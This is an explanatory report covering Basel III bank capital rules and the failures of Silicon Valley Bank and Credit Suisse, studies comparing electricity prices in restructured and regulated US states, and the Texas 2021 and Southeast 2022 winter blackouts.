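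By the end of 2022 the bank had about $15 billion of unrealised losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, slightly more than its common equity. None of these losses counted in the ratio. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling other bonds and planned to raise new capital. Most of its depositors had far more in their accounts than the government insured, and the next day they rushed to withdraw their money.

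American regulators have since proposed to close part of this gap. Under the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026), banks with between $100 billion and $700 billion of assets would have to count in their capital most of the unrealised gains and losses recorded in "accumulated other comprehensive income". These come mainly from bonds that a bank may sell before they mature. Silicon Valley Bank's losses on such bonds were only about $2.5 billion, so the change would have lowered its capital ratio to about 10%. The ratio would still have left out the much larger losses on its other bonds.

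How much the looser rules contributed is still in dispute. The Federal Reserve's April 2023 report blamed poor management, weakened regulation and lax oversight by its staff (Fortune, 2023). But in a passage quoted in Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), the Federal Reserve accepted that stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure, though it thought they would probably have made the bank more resilient.

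In an interview covered in *Fed's Bowman says new external review of Silicon Valley Bank failure underway* (Schroeder, 2026), Michelle Bowman, now the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, blamed the bank's collapse on failures of supervision and bank management. She did not list regulation among the causes. She had commissioned a new outside review. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators objected that several earlier reviews had already found deregulation to be a key contributor, and that Bowman had voted for it.

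The new review found that Federal Reserve staff knew, or should have known, about important weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank (Times of Oman, *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*, 2026). The review adds little independent evidence so far, because its preliminary findings assess the conclusions of three earlier government reviews (Campbell, *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, 2026).

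Credit Suisse had none of the American exemptions and had to meet Basel III's liquidity requirement, which obliges a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. At the end of 2022 it reported well over the required amount. But it had lost billions in 2021 when Archegos, an investment firm it lent to, collapsed. It lost another 7.3 billion francs in 2022, and clients kept leaving. In March 2023, days after the American failure, its largest shareholder ruled out investing more, and the run resumed. Emergency loans from the Swiss central bank didn't stop it.

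The bank under the stricter rules also failed, which is evidence that stricter Basel rules are not enough to save a bank whose clients have stopped trusting it. But the two failures are poor evidence that the rules make no difference, since both banks are in this comparison because they failed, and many others with similar ratios survived the same rise in interest rates. Credit Suisse also withstood months of withdrawals, while Silicon Valley Bank failed two days after its announcement. Credit Suisse's larger stock of liquid assets may have helped, but it also had more varied depositors and large loans from its central bank.

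In both cases the capital ratio was based on past accounts, while depositors were judging what the bank would be worth if it had to sell assets or kept losing money. A common capital formula can't make banks equally safe if it leaves out their main risks.

### The final rules in late 2026

According to a Basel Committee progress update, the Committee had agreed that the final Basel III standards would start on 1 January 2023. By March 2026, about 75% of its member jurisdictions had implemented them or were about to. The three largest Western financial jurisdictions are at different stages.

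| | Start of the main rules | Rules on trading risk | Banks' own models for credit risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 1 January 2025 | Planned for 1 January 2027, with temporary relief | Allowed, subject to the output floor |
| Britain | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; banks' own models from 1 January 2028 | Allowed with permission, subject to the output floor |
| United States | Not yet final | Part of the same proposal | To be abolished |

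The trading rules show how governments watch one another. The European Commission postponed them for two years, the longest delay EU law allowed, because it feared that EU banks would be at a disadvantage if it applied the rules before other major jurisdictions did. In June 2026 it adopted a multiplier that lets banks offset the resulting increases in capital requirements. According to MLex's *Bank-specific multiplier to offset Basel III rules put forward by EU Commission* (2026), this relief would last three years from January 2027 unless the European Parliament or the member governments objected within three months, or six if they asked for longer.

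Britain gave similar reasons for its delay. In *PS1/26*, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, cites competitiveness, growth and uncertainty about when other major jurisdictions would adopt the standards. It then delayed the rules on trading models by another year (A&O Shearman, *UK PRA final policy on implementation of Basel 3.1 standards*, 2026). It was still consulting on them in June 2026, partly to see how far Britain should align with other trading centres.

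In the United States, the largest banks now calculate their risk-weighted assets in two ways. The March 2026 proposal would replace both with a single method for banks with at least $700 billion of assets. According to Orrick's *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework* (2026), this method would use standard formulas for credit risk, but banks could still use models for trading risk. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026), in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, noted that the proposal had no deadline for compliance. On 1 December 2026, Bowman told Congress that the Federal Reserve should vote on the final rules that month (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*).

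The American plans have also become much easier on banks. A 2023 version would have raised capital requirements by an estimated 16% for the affected banks, and a 2024 version by 9% for the largest, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). These figures are only roughly comparable because they cover different groups of banks. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026) describes a version that would modestly reduce overall capital. All three versions were meant to implement the same international agreement.

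Officials in Europe and Britain openly cited regulatory competition as a reason for their delays, so it explains those delays well. It explains the American reversal less well, because a change of government and bank lobbying could have produced that without foreign pressure. Capital rules also have not fallen to the level of the laxest country, and the Federal Reserve still expects capital to be substantially higher than before the 2008 crisis.

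If the American proposal takes effect unchanged, the same loan to a company could have a standard risk weight at a bank in New York and a modelled one at a bank in London. The output floor would limit the difference for the bank as a whole, but not for that loan. The Committee grades how closely its members follow its standards. It rated Britain "largely compliant", the second-highest grade, on its rules for stable funding and large exposures, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025). It has only begun to assess how members have adopted the final rules on risk weights.

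## Electricity prices in restructured and regulated US states

For most of the twentieth century, nearly all US states relied on *vertically integrated utilities*, regulated monopolies that generate, transmit and sell electricity. Between 1995 and 2002, many states moved power stations out of these monopolies and into independent firms that sell at market prices. Others, especially in the Southeast and the Pacific Northwest, kept the old design. The two groups use the same technology and buy fuel in much the same markets, so comparing them should be easier than comparing whole countries.

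A *restructured state* is one where much of the generation has moved from regulated utilities to firms paid market prices. Borenstein and Bushnell (2015), in *The U.S. Electricity Industry After 20 Years of Restructuring*, prefer "restructuring" to the common term "deregulation" because local power lines are still regulated monopolies everywhere and a federal agency can withdraw a wholesale seller's right to charge market prices. Independent firms produced 1.6% of American electricity in 1997, 25% in 2002 and almost 35% in 2012.

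### Average cost and marginal cost

Under regulation, a state commission adds up what the utility spends on fuel, staff and equipment, allows it a return on the money it has invested, and sets prices that cover the total. Customers pay the *average cost* of all the plants. In a wholesale market, the grid operator calls on the cheapest plants first and adds more expensive ones until supply meets demand. Every plant receives the price needed to bring in the last plant. If firms compete, this price is close to the *marginal cost*, the cost of producing one more unit.

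Suppose a region needs 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) every hour and has three plants, whose fixed costs come to $2,800 an hour.

| | Before | After the gas price doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant (40 MWh), running cost per MWh | $10 | $10 |
| Coal plant (40 MWh), running cost per MWh | $25 | $25 |
| Gas plant (20 MWh), running cost per MWh | $40 | $80 |
| Running costs of all plants, per hour | $2,200 | $3,000 |
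| Fixed costs of all plants, per hour | $2,800 | $2,800 |
| Regulated price per MWh (average cost) | $50 | $58 |
| Market price per MWh (cost of the last plant) | $40 | $80 |

The gas plant supplies only a fifth of the electricity, so doubling its fuel cost raises the regulated price by 16%. The market price doubles, because the gas plant sets the price of all the electricity sold. If gas becomes cheap again, both prices return to where they started. Retail prices change by a smaller percentage because they also cover the cost of the power lines.

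At the lower gas price, the owners take in $4,000 an hour by selling at market prices. After running costs, they have $1,800 left towards fixed costs of $2,800, so they lose money and customers do better under the market. At the higher gas price, the owners collect $5,000 more than their running costs, and customers do better under regulation.

Low prices and high profits are both slow to correct, because a power station takes years to plan and build and then runs for decades. In theory, owners who can't cover their fixed costs close plants, which raises the market price, and high profits attract new plants, which lower it.

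### Choosing markets when gas was cheap

In the 1990s, utilities in most of the country had more plants than they needed, which made the average cost of power high, while cheap gas made the marginal cost low. Large industrial customers saw that wholesale power was cheaper than what they were paying and lobbied for the right to buy it. Borenstein and Bushnell argue that the main political motive for restructuring was to avoid paying for those plants, not to run them better.

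Customers mostly ended up paying anyway. The utilities argued that regulators had approved the plants and so owed them compensation for "stranded costs", investments that market prices would not repay. Most restructuring states agreed to compensate them in full, usually through extra charges during a transition period.

California also froze retail prices during the transition. When wholesale prices rose sharply in 2000, its two largest utilities had to sell power for less than they paid for it, and one of them, Pacific Gas & Electric, went bankrupt. Restructuring largely stopped across the country after 2002.

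Gas prices nearly tripled in the first half of the 2000s, and by 2007 the nuclear and coal plants in restructured states that utilities had treated as stranded assets were making large profits for their new owners. Illinois, Maryland and Maine started proceedings to reverse parts of their reforms but lost interest when gas prices collapsed after 2008.

States with expensive electricity were the most eager to restructure, so a simple comparison of price levels is poor evidence of restructuring's effects. *Pricing Data Confirms Families Pay More in Deregulated Electricity States*, by Power for Tomorrow, a group that campaigns against deregulation, reports that households in "deregulated" states paid an average of 21.80 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh) in 2024, 54% more than the 14.18 cents paid in regulated states. But Borenstein and Bushnell's figures, which cover all customers, show that prices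 in the states that restructured were already 56% higher in 1997, before most of them had changed anything.

### Prices from 1997 to 2012

Borenstein and Bushnell compared average electricity prices in restructured and regulated states, counting a state as restructured if independent firms produced at least 40% of its electricity in 2012. Sixteen states met that definition.

| Average price, cents per kWh | 1997 | 2007 | 2012 |
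|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated states | 5.67 | 7.23 | 8.57 |
| Restructured states | 8.83 | 11.99 | 11.95 |
| Gap | 3.16 | 4.76 | 3.38 |
| Gap as a share of the regulated price | 56% | 66% | 39% |

The difference in price increases between restructured and regulated states depends on the year in which the comparison ends. By 2007, prices had risen twice as much, in cents, in restructured states as in regulated ones, and *The New York Times* ran articles to that effect that year. By 2012, the increases were nearly the same, at 3.12 cents in restructured states and 2.90 cents in regulated ones.

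The later end date gives the fairer comparison because gas prices were about the same in real terms in 2012 as in 1997, whereas in 2007 they were close to their peak. The average wholesale price of gas delivered to cities rose 38% between 1997 and 2012, slightly less than general inflation.

The price gap between restructured and regulated states stayed about the same in cents but shrank relative to the price level. Prices across 48 individual states show the same pattern. Their standard deviation rose slightly, from 2.03 cents in 1997 to 2.30 cents in 2012, but fell from 30% to 24% of the mean. General inflation alone could account for the rise in cents.

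### How much gas prices explain

Borenstein and Bushnell also tested the gas explanation directly, with a regression that modeled yearly changes in each state's electricity price from 1998 to 2012. The explanatory variables were the share of electricity from independent firms, the change in the state's gas price, and the product of the two. The product term tests whether gas prices affect electricity prices more where independent firms produce a larger share of the electricity.

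Both prices are in logarithms, so the coefficient on gas is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in the electricity price that goes with a 1% change in the gas price. Without the product term, the coefficient is 0.051, so a 1% rise in the gas price goes with a rise of about 0.05% in the electricity price, and a doubling goes with a rise of about 3.6%. Borenstein and Bushnell write that a 1% rise in the gas price implies a 5% rise in the electricity price, which is about 100 times their estimate.

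With the product term included, the elasticity is 0.023 in a state with no independent generation and 0.041 in a state where all generation is independent. The first estimate is not significantly different from zero, but the difference between the two estimates is significant. This pattern matches the prediction from the three-plant example.

But these effects are too small to explain much of what happened to electricity prices before 2007. With these elasticities, a tripling of the gas price would raise electricity prices by about 2.6% with no independent generation and 4.6% with only independent generation, a difference of two percentage points. Between 1997 and 2007, prices rose by 28% in regulated states and 36% in restructured ones, a difference of eight points.

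The regression probably understates the effect of gas prices because it measures only changes within the same year. Many restructured states froze household prices for years, and utilities bought much of their power under long contracts, so a rise in gas prices could take several years to reach customers. The fall in the price gap after 2007 is better evidence for the gas explanation than the coefficients.

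Restructuring itself had no statistically significant effect on the yearly change in prices. Prices rose an estimated 0.6 percentage points a year faster where all generation was independent than where none was, with a standard error of 0.5 and a 90% interval of about −0.2 to 1.4 points. At the upper end of that interval, prices would be almost a quarter higher after 15 years, which most customers would not consider equivalent.

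### Lower costs and higher markups

Independent firms have a stronger reason to cut costs than regulated utilities, because they keep what they save. Several studies have found that costs fell. Davis and Wolfram, as summarised by Borenstein and Bushnell, found that restructured nuclear plants increased their output by about 10% relative to regulated ones. Cicala (2022), in *Imperfect Markets versus Imperfect Regulation in US Electricity Generation*, found that regions cut production costs by 5% by using markets to decide which plants run, mainly because they traded more electricity with each other.

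Customers gain from lower costs only if sellers pass on the savings. MacKay and Mercadal (2022), in *Deregulation, Market Power, and Prices*, argue that sellers did not. They used data from 1994 to 2016 on 78 investor-owned utilities in 17 restructured states and 76 in states that stayed regulated. They matched each utility in a restructured state to the three regulated utilities most like it in 1994 in size, fuel costs and fuel mix. They then measured the change in its prices and costs since 1999 and subtracted the average change for its three matches.

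The table shows the results in dollars per MWh. Ten dollars per MWh is one cent per kWh.

| Change since 1999, relative to matched utilities | 2000–2005 | 2006–2011 | 2012–2016 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail price | 3.91 | 12.60 | 6.98 | 7.87 |
| Fuel cost of the more expensive plants | −0.62 | −10.19 | −10.55 | −6.88 |
| Gross markup (retail price minus that fuel cost) | 4.47 | 22.65 | 17.67 | 14.68 |
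| Wholesale markup (wholesale price minus that fuel cost) | −1.59 | 13.23 | 17.26 | 8.93 |

Over the whole period, the gross markup rose by about $15 while costs fell by about $7, so customers paid about $8 more, or 10% of the 1999 price.

The wholesale markup is the most important part of the argument. In the three-plant example, the nuclear plant earns $70 per MWh above its running cost after the gas price doubles, which is normal in a competitive market. The gas plant, which sets the price, still earns nothing above its running cost. MacKay and Mercadal therefore measured markups against the most expensive quarter of each utility's generation. If even those plants receive much more than their fuel costs, sellers probably have *market power*, meaning they can hold prices above the competitive level.

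This is also their answer to Borenstein and Bushnell. A higher gas price should raise both the market price and the cost of the last plant, leaving the markup unchanged. Gas also became cheaper in the later years of their data, but wholesale markups stayed high.

The retail prices fit the gas explanation better. The extra amount customers paid in restructured states peaked in the years that included the highest gas prices, and was little more than half as large in 2012 to 2016. Sellers' market power alone can't easily explain why the price difference shrank while the wholesale markup grew.

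The estimate of the wholesale markup is also uncertain, with a standard error of $4.68 and a 95% interval for the whole period that just includes zero. In 1999 the utilities bought power for about $5 per MWh less than the measured fuel cost of the expensive plants, so that measure can't exactly match marginal cost. A constant error would cancel out when comparing changes over time, but the error may have varied because the plants in use and the way utilities bought power both changed a great deal.

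MacKay and Mercadal offer other evidence of market power. A few sellers dominated in most states, often because a utility had sold all its plants to a single buyer. Markups also rose more in states where fewer utilities had generated electricity before restructuring, but the correlation was only 0.36 across 16 states, not significantly different from zero. *Have Electricity Prices Risen Due to Market Power?*, a Knowledge Problem blog post on the study, objects to counting sellers within a single state, because many utilities can buy from multistate markets.

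The post also suggests that the higher markups might come from the cost of power lines or from early wind and solar contracts, which fixed high prices for 20 years. Power lines could explain part of the gross markup, which includes all delivery costs, but much less of the wholesale markup. MacKay and Mercadal consider renewable energy an unlikely cause because its share of generation grew at the same rate in both groups of states. But it could still have contributed if one group paid more for the same share.

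MacKay and Mercadal's main price measure is the default price that the old utility offers, although by 2016 competing retailers had won about half the market in restructured states. When they instead used an estimate of what customers actually paid, the calculated annual loss to consumers fell from $8.7 billion to $5.5 billion.

By contrast, Su (2014) found in *Have Customers Benefited from Electricity Retail Competition?* that competition between retailers significantly lowered prices for households, though not for commercial or industrial customers. The price freezes may explain this, since they mostly protected households and small businesses. In MacKay and Mercadal's data, commercial and industrial prices began to rise in 2001 and household prices only in 2006.

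In Illinois, for example, the state cut household prices by 15% and froze them for ten years. By 2001 the utilities had sold or transferred nearly all their plants, but mostly to companies with the same owners, and they kept buying power from those companies under long contracts. The freeze and the contracts ended at about the same time, and prices jumped in 2007. A study of Illinois that stopped in 2006 would therefore have measured prices set by the freeze rather than by the market.

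MacKay and Mercadal's study is still a working paper, listed as *Do Markets Reduce Prices?* on Mercadal's personal website. In a December 2022 version, quoted in The Spokesman-Review, they still concluded that higher markups more than offset the efficiency gains.

### California and the limits of each method

According to Knowledge Problem, Bushnell has replied that California accounts for much of the difference. He argues that price increases in the other restructured states do not look very different from those in regulated states.

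MacKay and Mercadal's estimates for each state partly support this. They estimate that restructuring raised prices by 20.7% in California, compared with 6.4% on average, and California accounts for about half of the net loss to consumers. The average effect in the other 16 states is about 4%. If that estimate is as uncertain as the original average, its 95% interval would just include zero.

California is also a poor example of a restructured state. After the crisis of 2000 and 2001, it ended retail competition and made the regulated utilities responsible again for buying much of the state's power, so high prices there in 2010 may be weak evidence about markets. But other states also have large estimated effects. Restructuring raised prices by about 12% in both New York and Texas, which has the most competitive retail market in the country. It lowered them by 12% in Illinois and by 3% to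 5% in Pennsylvania and Virginia. Because the effects vary so much, the average depends heavily on which states are in the sample.

The price comparison also depends on which states count as restructured. MacKay and Mercadal include Oregon, which opened its market only to a few industrial customers. RTO Insider reported that McCullough, an analyst who supplied figures for a 2023 *New York Times* article on deregulation, had instead compared states inside and outside organised wholesale markets. That is a different comparison, because many regulated states belong to such markets. In 2005, only two of the ten states in the Midwest market had restructured.

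The studies disagree partly because their methods hold different things constant.

| Method | What it holds constant | What can still affect the result |
|---|---|---|
| Borenstein and Bushnell's averages, 1997 and 2012 | The price gap that existed in 1997 and, by luck, the real price of gas | Anything else that changed more in one group than in the other |
| Borenstein and Bushnell's regression | Lasting differences in price levels; changes in the gas price in the same year | Delayed effects of gas; state policies; national trends |
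| MacKay and Mercadal's matching | The price gap in 1999; shocks that affect utilities of similar size and fuel mix equally | State policies; the cost of power lines; the way each design responds to gas prices |

Matching utilities on fuel mix ensures that both face the same rise in costs when gas becomes more expensive, but their prices still respond differently because regulated prices follow average cost and restructured prices follow marginal cost. MacKay and Mercadal's estimate for retail prices therefore includes the effect that Borenstein and Bushnell describe, and only MacKay and Mercadal's markups can separate that effect from market power. No method removes spillovers. Regulated utilities trade with their restructured neighbours, so restructuring may have changed prices in both groups.

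The two studies' findings are closer than they first appear. Both find that costs at power stations fell, and neither finds that restructuring clearly lowered the prices customers paid. Borenstein and Bushnell's averages imply that by 2012 prices had risen by $2 per MWh more in restructured states. MacKay and Mercadal's estimate for 2012 to 2016 is about $7, with a standard error of nearly $4, so the $2 figure is well within its margin of error.

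### Prices up to 2026

Electricity prices have risen sharply since 2019, but much less after adjusting for inflation. The average inflation-adjusted price in 2025 was 3% above its 2019 level, according to *Factors Impacting Retail Electricity Prices in the United States*, a presentation by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle (Wiser, Barbose and colleagues, 2026). Most of that rise came between 2024 and 2025, when real prices increased by 2.6% (Utility Dive, 2026). Before adjusting for inflation, prices rose from 2019 by 33% for households, 26% for commercial customers and 27% for industrial customers.

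Price increases differed widely between states. Between 2019 and 2025, prices rose 39% in California, 37% in both Maine and Washington, D.C., 21% in Maryland, 20% in New York and 17% in New Jersey, according to University of California, Berkeley, figures reported by The Center Square. These figures are probably adjusted for inflation, because New York's increase would otherwise be below the national average. All these places restructured their electricity systems, which looks like strong evidence against markets.

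But much of the increase came from parts of the system that restructuring did not change. California's utilities have spent heavily on preventing wildfires and on insurance against wildfire claims. Storms have added to costs in other states, and utilities in many places are spending more on power lines. Power lines are a regulated monopoly under both designs, and their owners recover the cost from customers in much the same way. A state's geography and its regulators' decisions therefore affect this part of the bill more than who owns the power stations does.

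Natural gas prices rose steeply again after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and had eased by 2024. As in the 2000s, the effect on bills varied between states, and a comparison ending in 2022 would again have measured prices in the market states at an unfavorable time.

Growing demand, much of it from data centres, can raise or lower electricity prices. The U.S. Energy Information Administration points out that extra sales can lower prices by spreading fixed costs over more electricity, as long as the growth doesn't require expensive new investment. Where plants and power lines lack spare capacity, demand can raise prices quickly, as it has in PJM, the wholesale market that covers Washington, D.C., and all or part of 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois.

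PJM pays plants for electricity and also for being available when demand is highest, which is meant to prevent blackouts. An auction sets the price of this *capacity*. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for the year that began in June 2024 to about $270 for the next year and $329, the maximum then allowed, for the year after that. Forecasts of demand from data centres had risen while older plants were closing.

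Suppose a utility's customers use 1 megawatt at their peak and 60% of that on average, or 14.4 MWh a day. If the utility buys all its capacity at the auction price, the first increase of $241 a day adds about $17 per MWh to its costs, or 1.7 cents per kWh. That is more than twice the average effect MacKay and Mercadal attribute to restructuring. Customers' bills may rise gradually, because utilities in many restructured states buy power for default service in overlapping three-year contracts.

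PJM also includes vertically integrated utilities, such as those in West Virginia. A utility that owns enough plants to cover 90% of its needs pays the higher price only for the other 10%, which adds less than 0.2 cents. The result is the same if it sells its plants' capacity in the auction and buys back what it needs, provided its regulator passes the revenue on to customers. Customers are only partly protected, because the utility still has to buy what it lacks, and if demand keeps growing it will have to build new plants and charge customers for them.

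Customers of the integrated utilities also paid for their protection. When capacity cost $29, they were still paying the full fixed costs of the utilities' plants, while customers in restructured states could get capacity for very little. As with gas in 2007, the price jump shows which customers are more exposed to a shortage, but a fair comparison of what the two groups pay would also have to include the earlier years when capacity was cheap.

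## Winter blackouts under two kinds of electricity system

Customers of a vertically integrated utility pay the fixed costs of its power stations every year, so they might expect a more reliable supply. Two winter storms give some evidence on whether they get it. In February 2021, some people in Texas, a restructured state, went without power for as long as four days. In December 2022, integrated utilities in the Southeast also cut off customers. These utilities included the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility that serves about 10 million people, and Duke Energy, a private company with regulated monopolies in the Carolinas.

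Most of the evidence comes from joint inquiries by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021) covers Texas and two neighbouring regions. *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023) covers the entire US part of the eastern grid. Both reports' totals for failed plants therefore include many places that had no blackouts.

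### Who pays for a plant to survive the cold

In 2021, Texas generators earned money mainly by selling energy. The price was capped at $9,000 per MWh and reached that level during the storm, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration. A 100 MW plant that ran for 70 hours at that price, and had sold none of its output in advance, would have taken in $63 million. If such a storm came once every ten years, that revenue would average about $6 million a year, enough to pay for substantial insulation. In theory, the market already rewarded plants that could run in extreme cold.

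Many owners still didn't prepare. Some may have thought such a storm too unlikely to plan for, and insulating a gas plant does little if its supplier's wells freeze.

Integrated utilities have a different incentive. Duke can recover from its customers any spending that state regulators accept as reasonable, and TVA sets its own prices to cover its costs, so both can afford to protect their plants. But they lose little revenue in a blackout of a few hours, so the pressure to prepare has to come from regulators, politicians or the utility's own engineers.

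### What failed in the two storms

The table gives each cause as a share of all separate failures, which include plants that shut down, ran at reduced output or did not start.

| | February 2021 | December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Generating units that failed at least once | 1,045 | 1,702 |
| Largest unplanned loss at one time | 65,622 MW | 90,500 MW |
| Failures from freezing | 44% | 31% |
| Failures from fuel problems | 31% | 24% |
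| Failures from mechanical or electrical faults | 21% | 41% |
| Share of the freezing failures that happened at temperatures the unit should have tolerated | 81% | Over 75% |
| Demand cut off at the worst points | 20,000 MW in Texas, 3,418 MW in neighbouring regions | Over 5,400 MW, including over 3,000 MW by TVA and over 2,000 MW by Duke and others in the Carolinas |
| Duration of the cuts | Nearly three days without a break in Texas | Nearly eight hours in total at TVA |

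The TVA duration comes from FERC and NERC's *December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott Grid Operations* (2023).

Freezing often starts in small parts such as sensing lines, the thin pipes that carry pressure or water-level signals to a power station's instruments. According to Power Magazine's *Five Winters After Uri*, these lines freeze easily because they often lack insulation and heating, and the fluid in them barely moves. The control system may then shut down an otherwise working plant. In both storms, most freezing failures happened at temperatures above the minimum the owner had stated for the unit. Owners had either overestimated what their plants could withstand or let the protection decay.

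In both storms, mechanical and electrical faults also became more common as temperatures fell, and the cold probably caused some of them. Freezing and these faults together made up 65% of the failures in 2021 and 72% in 2022. The two storms may therefore have been more alike than they look from the separate figures, where freezing seems to have mattered less in 2022.

Both regions also depended on gas. In February 2021, gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana fell by more than half at its lowest point. In December 2022, it fell by between 23% and 54% in the Marcellus and Utica shale formations, which supply much of the East. Many gas plants had cheaper contracts that gave them no firm right to fuel or pipeline space, so they were among the first to lose supply when households turned up their heating. Goggin (2026) testified to Congress that gas accounted for 55% of unplanned outages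 in 2021 and 63% in 2022. Coal offered little protection. WPLN reported that TVA could not fully run three of its four coal plants or 10 of its 17 gas plants.

Meteorologists predicted both storms well in advance, but forecasts of electricity demand were worse. On the evening before the Texas blackouts began, demand reached 69,871 MW. The most extreme case that ERCOT, the state's grid operator, had planned for that winter was about 67,200 MW. In December 2022, demand was higher than expected in the southern part of MISO, the market that runs from the Midwest to the Gulf coast.

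### Why the Texas blackouts were so much worse

At least 210 people died in the 2021 storm, most of them because of the power cuts, from causes such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. Some later estimates of the death toll exceed 800. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the loss to the Texas economy at $80 billion to $130 billion. TVA withheld at most about 24,000 MWh from its customers (3,000 MW for eight hours). If the Texas cuts averaged only half their peak over 70 hours, customers there went without 700,000 MWh, nearly 30 times as much.

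The weather was part of the reason. Low temperatures were as much as 40 to 50°F (22 to 28°C) below normal in 2021 and mostly 15 to 30°F (8 to 17°C) below normal in 2022, although the later storm was windier. Texas also lost far more of its supply. For over two days, ERCOT had an average of 34,000 MW out of service, nearly half its record winter demand. TVA's unplanned losses on the first day of its power cuts were nearly a fifth of its peak demand.

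Long blackouts become much more likely as the shortage grows. Grid operators try to rotate the cuts so that each neighbourhood loses power for only an hour or so, but they avoid circuits that serve hospitals and other essential users. Suppose those circuits account for half of demand. If a utility has to cut 10% of demand and spreads the cut over the other half, each customer there is without power a fifth of the time. If it has to cut 20,000 MW out of 70,000 MW, those customers are without power 57% of the time. Texas utilities struggled to rotate the cuts at all, and some homes stayed without power while others kept theirs.

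When plants fail, the remaining generators slow down under the extra load and the frequency of the current drops. If it stays too low for too long, more plants disconnect to prevent damage. Early on 15 February, the frequency on ERCOT's grid was below the critical level for over four minutes. After nine minutes, about 17,000 MW of generation would have disconnected, which could have blacked out the whole Texas grid.

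The best evidence on market design comes from comparing Texas with the two neighboring regions that the same storm hit, the Southwest Power Pool (SPP) and the southern part of MISO. Most utilities in both regions are vertically integrated.

| February 2021 | ERCOT | SPP | Southern MISO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average generation unavailable | 34,000 MW for over two days | 20,000 MW for over four days | 14,500 MW for two days |
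| Units with no winter plan | 7% | 15% | 4% |
| Largest cut because of a generation shortage | 20,000 MW | 2,718 MW | 700 MW |
| Duration of those cuts | Nearly three days | Just over four hours in total | Just over two hours |

The integrated regions kept far more customers connected, but SPP's plants were no better prepared on paper than those in Texas. Electricity from the east, where the weather was milder, helped most. Transfers into MISO peaked at nearly 13,000 MW, and some of that power went on to SPP. ERCOT could import only slightly more than 1,000 MW. Its grid stays within the state to avoid federal regulation, according to Texas Monthly.

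This isolation is an institutional choice, separate from the choice to pay generators only for energy. Texas could keep its market and build more lines to its neighbours. Those lines would help most when the neighbours have spare power, but a large storm can leave them short too. The December 2022 storm was about 2,000 miles wide, and PJM, the large market to the north of the Carolinas and Tennessee, had to reduce the emergency power it was sending to TVA.

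### El Paso's plants

El Paso, in the far west of Texas, belongs to the western grid. El Paso Electric, the city's utility, told KENS 5 that about 3,000 of its customers lost power in the 2021 storm, 1,000 of them for less than five minutes. A freeze in 2011 had left hundreds of thousands without power for long periods. After that freeze, the utility spent millions of dollars protecting its plants and built a new one with equipment that can withstand −10°F (−23°C), according to The Texas Tribune's *You might have heard that Texas has its own power grid* (2021).

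Comparing El Paso Electric in 2021 with itself in 2011 shows the effect of preparing plants for winter better than comparing it with the rest of Texas, because El Paso Electric is also vertically integrated, can import power from other states and owns part of a nuclear plant in Arizona. The utility had the same design and belonged to the same grid in both years, but its plants were ready only in 2021. The 2011 freeze was probably harsher there, so milder weather may account for some of the improvement. Still, TVA and Duke had much the same design as El Paso Electric and had blackouts in 2022, which also suggests that preparation mattered more than design.

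Design could still affect whether anyone prepares. The Baker Institute's *Electric Cooperatives, the Lone Shining Utility Star* suggests that a regulated utility responsible for everything from power lines to sales can respond better than several separate firms. It offers this as one possible explanation for customers' views of their utilities after the storm. After 2011, El Paso had a single company to hold responsible, which could also pay for repairs, while dozens of competing generators on the main Texas grid each had a small share of the responsibility.

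But TVA and Duke were also single companies, and they were not ready, despite warnings from blackouts elsewhere. A utility may not spend money on winter preparation until it has had a disaster of its own. Maryland Matters' *A year after devastating winter storm, power plant problems ‘still likely’* reports that Duke's power cuts affected about 500,000 customers and that South Carolina's regulatory staff found numerous "areas for improvement" in Duke's cold-weather preparations.

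### From advice to rules

After the 2011 freeze, which also caused blackouts on the main Texas grid, federal staff recommended many of the measures that would have helped in 2021. FERC's chairman said in a statement quoted by Community Impact (2021) that these recommendations were "not acted on". Cold weather threatened the grid again in 2014 and 2018, and FERC and NERC repeated the advice. In 2021 the largest unplanned loss was more than four times that of 2011. Ten years of poor results had led to few repairs, so feedback was very weak while the advice was voluntary.

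After the 2021 disaster, Texas required power stations and transmission companies to protect their equipment, and ERCOT had made 4,079 inspections by October 2025. The state also dealt with the way gas and electricity shortages made each other worse. Many gas facilities need electricity, so when ERCOT cut their power in 2021, gas-fired power stations lost fuel and the electricity shortage grew. The head of the Texas Oil and Gas Association told Michigan Public (2026) that the rules had prevented many gas field operations from registering as critical users before the storm, and that many have since registered. Those operations should now be among the last to lose power.

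Federal rules came more slowly. FERC approved the first version of NERC's winter standard for power stations in February 2023, two months after the blackouts in the Southeast. The third version took effect in October 2025 and covers 1,314 owners, both in Texas and in states with integrated utilities. Owners have two years to repair existing freeze protection and four years to install new protection. Units that start commercial operation in October 2027 or later must be able to run at their "extreme cold weather temperature" from the first day.

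This temperature is set so that only 0.2% of winter hours at the plant's site since 2000 have been colder. December, January and February have about 2,160 hours, so a site falls below its limit for about four hours in an average winter. But those hours come in clusters. During the December 2022 storm, Knoxville, Tennessee, was below its limit for about 25 hours, nearly as many as in six average winters. A plant can therefore comply with the standard and still fail in the kind of storm that causes blackouts.

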